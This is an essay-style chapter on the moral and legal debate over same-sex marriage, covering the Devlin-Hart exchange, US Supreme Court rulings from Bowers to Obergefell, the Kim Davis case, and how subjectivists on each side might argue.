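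Whether the tax bill penalised Windsor for marrying a woman depends on whom we compare her with, just as the case of Nozick's slave owner who proposes to skip a beating depended on a comparison. An unmarried partner would have paid the same tax, so by that comparison she lost nothing, but other widows would have paid none. Ana compares Windsor with other widows because she thinks Windsor was a widow, and Ben rejects the comparison because he thinks she wasn't. They can therefore agree on the definition of coercion and all the facts and still disagree about whether the government coerced her. The couples also wanted some things that had little to do with force, such as the word "married" on a death certificate. That word is partly a mark of respect, and withholding respect is not coercion, even if it hurts badly.

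Ben has clearer examples. Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences after the *Obergefell* ruling because of her religious beliefs. She spent six days in jail and later faced $100,000 in damages and $260,000 in lawyers' fees, according to Good Morning America's *Supreme Court denies Kim Davis' petition to revisit same-sex marriage ruling* (2025). Some states can also penalise a baker who turns away a gay couple. Such penalties are coercion on the plain definition, which leaves open whether they are wrong.

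### Devlin and Hart on private vice

Ana's complaint about bans is partly that they rest on nothing except disapproval. Two English lawyers had a famous argument about whether that is a good enough reason for a law. In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden recommended legalising private sex between consenting men, on the ground that some private immorality is "not the law's business". Patrick Devlin, a judge, attacked this principle in a lecture in 1959, which he reprinted in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1965). He reasoned roughly as follows:

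1. A society needs shared moral ideas to hold it together, just as it needs a government.
2. A society may use the law to protect whatever it needs in order to survive.
3. So no part of morality is in principle beyond the reach of the law.

Devlin thought that lawmakers should tolerate as much freedom as society could stand, and should act only when an ordinary person, the sort who might sit on a jury, felt real disgust rather than mere dislike after considering the matter calmly. In 1965 he even signed a letter to *The Times* supporting the reform Wolfenden had proposed.

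The argument does not require the shared morality to be true. Devlin said that monogamy had entered English life because it was Christian, but stayed because it was built into the house and nobody could remove it without bringing the house down. A subjectivist can say the same, and if she wants her society to survive, she can also accept step 2 as a statement of what she wants.

H. L. A. Hart replied in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). He agreed that no society could last without some shared morality, such as rules against violence and theft. But he said Devlin had no evidence that tolerating unusual sex lives would make a society fall apart, and compared the idea to the Emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. Devlin may instead have meant that a society *is* its moral ideas, so that it ends when they change. Step 1 is then true by definition, but there is no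 obvious reason to prevent such an ending, since the change may be an improvement.

Devlin answered that he had claimed only that any departure from shared morals could be dangerous, as disloyalty to the state could be, not that every departure was. One man who gets drunk every night does not threaten society, but half the population doing so might. This reply is fair, but it supports acting against a practice only once the danger appears.

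Hart also considered people who are distressed by knowing that others are doing something immoral in private. If the law protected them from that distress, he argued, people would be free to do only what nobody seriously objects to. Dworkin later raised the same problem, that of external preferences, against utilitarians. Hart's argument, like Dworkin's, will convince people who want more liberty than that. After Parliament legalised sex in private between men over 21 in England and Wales in 1967, English society changed a good deal but did not disintegrate.

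### Disapproval in the Supreme Court

American judges faced the same question in *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986). Michael Hardwick, arrested in his bedroom, argued that nothing supported Georgia's law except the majority's belief that gay sex was immoral. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this belief was enough. Justice Byron White wrote that the law "is constantly based on notions of morality", and that the courts would be very busy if they struck down every law that embodied a moral choice. Justice Harry Blackmun quoted Hart in his dissent and wrote that merely knowing that others don't live by your values does not give you an interest the law should recognise.

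The Court began to change its position ten years later in *Romer v. Evans* (1996), when it struck down an amendment to Colorado's constitution. The state's voters had passed the amendment to stop the state and its cities from protecting gay people against discrimination. The Court held that a bare desire to harm an unpopular group is not a legitimate purpose for a law, and that only hostility seemed to explain such a broad amendment. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that people may be hostile to conduct they think wrong, such as murder, polygamy or cruelty to animals.

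The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Bowers* in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), a case that began when Houston police, answering a report of a weapons disturbance, entered John Lawrence's home and said they saw him having sex with another man. Since *Bowers*, the number of states with sodomy laws had fallen from 25 to 13, and the Court noted that these states rarely enforced them against consenting adults in private. Justice Anthony Kennedy accepted that many people sincerely thought gay sex immoral, but said the issue was whether a majority could use the criminal law to enforce that view on everyone. He also thought the laws did damage beyond the punishment itself, and in a passage that the National Constitution Center's *Lawrence v. Texas (2003)* highlights, he called them an invitation to discriminate against gay people in public and in private.

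Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result because Texas punished only same-sex couples, and she thought moral disapproval of a group could not justify treating it differently. Scalia wrote that the decision "effectively decrees the end of all morals legislation", including laws against bigamy, adult incest and bestiality. He also accused the majority of pretending to leave marriage aside while using logic that led straight to it, as Gordon (2022) recounts in *Moralism, the Fear of Social Chaos*. He was right that the logic led to marriage. In *United States v. Windsor* (2013), Edith Windsor won her money back. Kennedy's opinion cited a congressional report that had defended the federal definition of marriage partly as an expression of "moral disapproval of homosexuality", and concluded that the law's main purpose was to mark some marriages as inferior.

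Kennedy was gentler in *Obergefell*. He wrote that many opponents of same-sex marriage had "decent and honorable" reasons, but that when their opposition becomes law, the state puts its authority behind an exclusion that demeans people. Chief Justice John Roberts, one of the four dissenters, made the same complaint about the Court that Ana makes about Ben, because he thought the majority had imposed its own moral views on a question that belonged to voters.

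A subjectivist cannot adopt the principle in *Lawrence* unchanged, because on her theory laws against murder also rest on people's disapproval. If disapproval could never justify a law, she would have to repeal them all. She needs to distinguish disapproving of an act because of what it does to somebody from disapproving of it regardless of its effect on anyone. Ana can say that she wants laws to rest only on the first kind of disapproval. This test divides Scalia's examples fairly well, since murder and cruelty to animals have victims. Polygamy among willing adults may not, and anyone who wants to keep it illegal has to show that it harms somebody or admit to enforcing the second kind of disapproval.

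Ben does not have to share Ana's wish. If he believes that a society should uphold decency for its own sake, he and Ana each have an attitude about what laws are for. The *Lawrence* opinion gives him no reason to change his attitude unless he already cares about the liberty it protects.

### The law at the end of 2026

*Obergefell* still requires every state to license same-sex marriages and to recognise those from other states. McFall (2026), in *State constitutions with same-sex marriage restrictions after Virginia vote*, counts 27 state constitutions that still contain restrictions, which the states cannot use to stop couples marrying while the ruling stands. In November 2026, Virginia voters approved an amendment that replaces the ban they adopted in 2006 with a guarantee that two adults may marry regardless of sex, gender or race. WTVR reported the result on election night in *Virginia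 same-sex marriage constitutional amendment passes, AP projects* (2026). Virginia will leave the list when the amendment takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Respect for Marriage Act of 2022 would partly protect same-sex marriage if the Court overturned *Obergefell*. States could stop issuing licences to same-sex couples, but the federal government and every state would still have to recognise a same-sex marriage that was valid where the couple married.

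Kim Davis asked the Supreme Court whether her right to practise her religion protected her from paying damages for emotional distress, and whether it should overturn *Obergefell*, according to SCOTUSblog's *Davis v. Ermold* (2025). Religion Clause's *Supreme Court Denies Review in Same-Sex Marriage Case* (2025) notes that the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had upheld the award against her. The appeals court reasoned that Davis had a right to her beliefs but no authority to use her office to act on them, according to TechNews' *Supreme Court declines to hear Davis case challenging Obergefell* (2025).

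The Court declined to hear her appeal on 10 November 2025 without comment, as Sherman (2025) reported in *Supreme Court rejects call to overturn its decision legalizing same-sex marriage nationwide*. When the Court declines to hear a case, the lower court's judgment stands, but the justices have not decided who was right. McFall therefore goes too far in writing that the Court's action reaffirmed the principle that officials may not use their religion to deny other people's rights.

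Opponents are still contesting *Obergefell*. Thomas wrote in 2022 that the Court should reconsider it, and Miller (2026), in *Obergefell v. Hodges Should Be Overturned*, calls it one of the most egregious examples of judicial activism in modern history. The Advocate's *Samuel Alito blames marriage equality for America’s ‘decisive’ turn ‘against religious liberty’* (2026) reports that Justice Samuel Alito's 2026 book contains the charge that the ruling would "drive believers out of public life". But according to Rohn (2026), in *Yes, They’re Coming for Marriage*, Alito told an interviewer that he saw no realistic prospect of the Court overturning it.

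Private businesses have had more success than Davis. In *Masterpiece Cakeshop* (2018), the Court ruled for a Colorado baker who would not make a cake for a gay couple's wedding, but only because state officials had shown hostility to his religion. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), it held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites that expressed a message she rejected. Neither ruling lets a business refuse to serve gay customers altogether. *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy* is before the Court this term. Rohn, who runs a gay rights organisation in Minnesota, describes the issue as whether a religious school can seek public funding while discriminating against gay students and families.

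### What marriage is for

Sherif Girgis, Robert George and Ryan Anderson set out the most developed argument against same-sex marriage in *What Is Marriage?* (2012). Unlike Davis, they do not appeal to religion. On their conjugal view, marriage unites two people completely, in body as well as mind, in a permanent and exclusive bond that is naturally suited to having and raising children. They compare bodily union to the way a heart and lungs are parts of one organism because they work together for the good of the whole. They argue that a man and a woman who have sex work together in a similar way towards reproduction, and that two men or two women cannot.

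Defenders of this view can answer Ana that the couple of seventy can still perform the kind of act that reproduction requires, whether or not it results in a child, just as a baseball team that loses every game is still a baseball team. Andrew Koppelman, a legal scholar who supports same-sex marriage, criticized earlier versions of the argument by saying that a sterile person's organs are no more suited to reproduction than an unloaded gun is to shooting. Defenders reply that a gun's purpose comes from the people who use it, while an organ's purpose is natural.

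Even if Girgis, George and Anderson are right about organs, it is hard to see why this biological fact should matter so much. Their view seems to imply that a man left unable to have intercourse by an accident cannot marry the woman who nurses him, even if they are as devoted as any other couple. Girgis, George and Anderson regard bodily union as part of a basic human good, but someone who disagrees will not find that premise in biology.

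They have a better argument against their opponents, which is to ask why marriage should involve sex, last for life or be limited to two people if it is only a loving commitment to share a home and its burdens. Joyce and Sybil Burden, English sisters who had lived together all their lives, raised a practical version of this question. They complained that when one died the other would owe inheritance tax, which a surviving spouse or civil partner would not. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their claim in 2008. Their position was much like Edith Windsor's, and anyone who sympathises with her has to explain the difference.

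The philosopher John Corvino, who debated Maggie Gallagher in *Debating Same-Sex Marriage* (2012), starts from what marriage does for people. It gives them someone whose job is to look after them, which is good for them and spares the rest of us some of the work. Gay people fall in love and need care in old age like everybody else. Gallagher thought the public purpose of marriage was to connect children with their mothers and fathers. Corvino can accept this as one purpose, since letting two women marry takes no child away from a mother and father who would have raised it.

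That is a good reply to Gallagher, but it doesn't help much with the Burdens, who also looked after each other. Ana might say that the sisters were already legally family, while two strangers who fall in love need some way to become family. Or she might give the sisters their tax exemption without calling them married.

### Sandel's doubts about neutrality

Many supporters of same-sex marriage hope to avoid arguing about what marriage is for by saying that the state should let adults choose. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher who is sympathetic to same-sex marriage, thinks this cannot work. In *Justice* (2009) he points out that a state can recognise only marriages between a man and a woman, recognise same-sex marriages too, or recognise none and leave marriage to churches and other private groups. Only the last option is neutral about which relationships deserve public honour. If the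 state had to respect every free choice, it could not refuse three people who wanted to marry one another.

Sandel finds support in the decision that made Massachusetts the first American state to allow same-sex marriage, *Goodridge v. Department of Public Health* (2003). Chief Justice Margaret Marshall began by saying that the court's job was not to impose its own moral code. But she then praised marriage for celebrating companionship, intimacy and fidelity, and argued that its essential feature was a permanent and exclusive commitment, since even people on their deathbeds may marry. Sandel thinks she needed this second argument because the first gave no reason for the state to honour marriage at all.

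Sandel makes the same point about slavery in *Democracy's Discontent* (1996). In his 1858 debates with Abraham Lincoln, Stephen Douglas argued that his plan to let the territories decide on slavery would put the moral question aside for the sake of peace. Lincoln answered that this made sense only to people who saw nothing wrong in slavery. Nobody who thought it wrong could logically say "he don't care whether a wrong is voted up or voted down". Sandel concludes that whether we should put a moral question aside depends partly on the answer to it.

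Lincoln's point does not depend on moral realism. Ana opposes slavery everywhere, so she cares how the settlers vote. She may put other disagreements aside for the sake of peace, but which ones she puts aside depends on what she thinks the losers would suffer, as we would expect from Sandel's argument.

### Whether support for same-sex marriage rests on subjectivism

Some conservatives say that supporters of same-sex marriage have given up on moral truth. In *The Clash of Orthodoxies* (2001), Robert George links secular liberal views about sex and marriage to Hume's idea that reason can only serve our desires. Other critics point to a sentence that Kennedy quoted in *Lawrence* from a 1992 abortion case, about the right to define "one's own concept of existence, of meaning, of the universe". Scalia said that if the sentence meant people could act on such concepts without government regulation,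 it was "the passage that ate the rule of law".

The sentence describes a right, though it may sound relativist. It would be odd for a relativist to think this right binds every government, whatever its citizens want. Under this right, the state must not force people's answers to such questions, which is compatible with some answers being true and others false. Locke, for example, thought there was one true religion and that magistrates should not impose it.

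Many supporters of same-sex marriage are also firm objectivists. Ralph Wedgwood, who supplied two of the counterexamples to Enoch's principle, is a moral realist and has argued for same-sex marriage since the 1990s. *The Fundamental Argument for Same-Sex Marriage* (1999) argues that marriage has a widely understood social meaning, which lets couples show others how serious their commitment is, and that justice requires the state to let same-sex couples marry too. Rachels also thought there were better reasons for gay rights than against them. Although George and Wedgwood agree that there is a truth about marriage, they still disagree about what it is.

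Opponents of same-sex marriage don't have to be objectivists either. Devlin's defence of laws that enforce morality depended only on most people sharing that morality. If Ben discovered that there were no moral facts, he could still hate the idea of two men marrying.

### The two cases without moral facts

Suppose, then, that Ana and Ben are both blunt subjectivists and know it. Ana can say:

1. I want people who love each other to be able to promise their lives to each other publicly, and I want the law to treat such promises alike.
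2. A law that admits only couples of a man and a woman does not treat them alike.
3. So I am against that law.

Ben can say:

1. I want the law to honour, above other relationships, the kind of union that can produce children.
2. A law that gives same-sex couples the same status does not do this.
3. So I am against that law.

Both arguments judge a law by what the speaker wants, without relying on an unstated standard. The other arguments do less well on the same test.

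| Argument | The attitude behind it | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: couples need the security that marriage brings | She wants them to be secure | Survives, given the facts |
| Ana: disapproval alone cannot justify a law | She wants people to be free unless they harm someone | Needs this added value and a view of what counts as harm |
| Ana: morality is taste, so Ben must not impose his | None | Fails |
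| Ben: marriage is by nature between a man and a woman | He wants the law to treat it that way | Survives as a wish, but has no authority over Ana |
| Ben: recognition will weaken marriage | He wants marriages to be strong | Survives only if the prediction is true |
| Ben: judges forced recognition on the public | He wants voters to decide | Needs this added value, even when he loses |
| Ben: Ana's view is just a preference, so the law can ignore it | None | Fails, since his is one too |

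Ben predicts that recognition will weaken marriage. In 2024 researchers at RAND, a research institute, reviewed studies from the twenty years since the first American same-sex weddings and found no sign that same-sex marriage had made other couples less likely to marry or more likely to divorce. Ben may reply that an institution can lose its meaning long before marriage and divorce rates change. That is possible, but he would then have to say what other effects he expects to see.

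His wish for voters to decide has become less useful to him. In 2006 a majority of Virginia voters approved the ban he wanted, and in 2026 a majority repealed it. If he really wants voters to decide, he should accept the new result as he accepted the old one. A subjectivist may admit that he only wanted voters to decide when they agreed with him, but that leaves him with one reason to oppose same-sex marriage instead of the two he seemed to have.

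Ana has similar trouble with her principle about disapproval. She wants the state to restrict only harmful conduct, but she also wants it to penalise a baker who refuses to make a wedding cake. She can say that the refusal harms the couple, who may feel humiliated even if there is another bakery across the street. But if humiliation counts as harm, Ben will say that believers also feel humiliated when the state treats them as bigots. Ana must either count both and weigh them, or count only the kinds of humiliation she thinks people should not have to bear. Her theory allows this, but she cannot then claim that her principle is neutral between the couple and the believers.

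Subjectivism supplies no default law that applies until somebody justifies departing from it. A state that recognises no marriages acts on somebody's preferences just as much as one that recognises them all. So when Ana and Ben accuse each other of imposing a preference, both are right and neither gains an advantage. They would do better to compare what each law would make the other do without. Under Ben's law, a woman might owe $363,053 because her wife has died. Under Ana's, Ben keeps his own marriage and all its rights, but he has to live in a country that uses the word "marriage" to mean something else. Ana thinks her law plainly deprives people of less. Ben may agree and still prefer his own law if he cares more about the meaning of marriage than about the couples, or he may find that he doesn't.

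Some of Ana and Ben's disagreement is about arrangements that neither of them cares much about. Davis objected to licences that carried her name, and she had also told her deputies not to issue any. In 2016 Kentucky removed clerks' names from the form. Ana can welcome that change because she wanted the couple to have a licence, with or without Davis's name on it. A clerk who shares Ben's views can welcome it too, unless he wanted the couple to be refused a licence.
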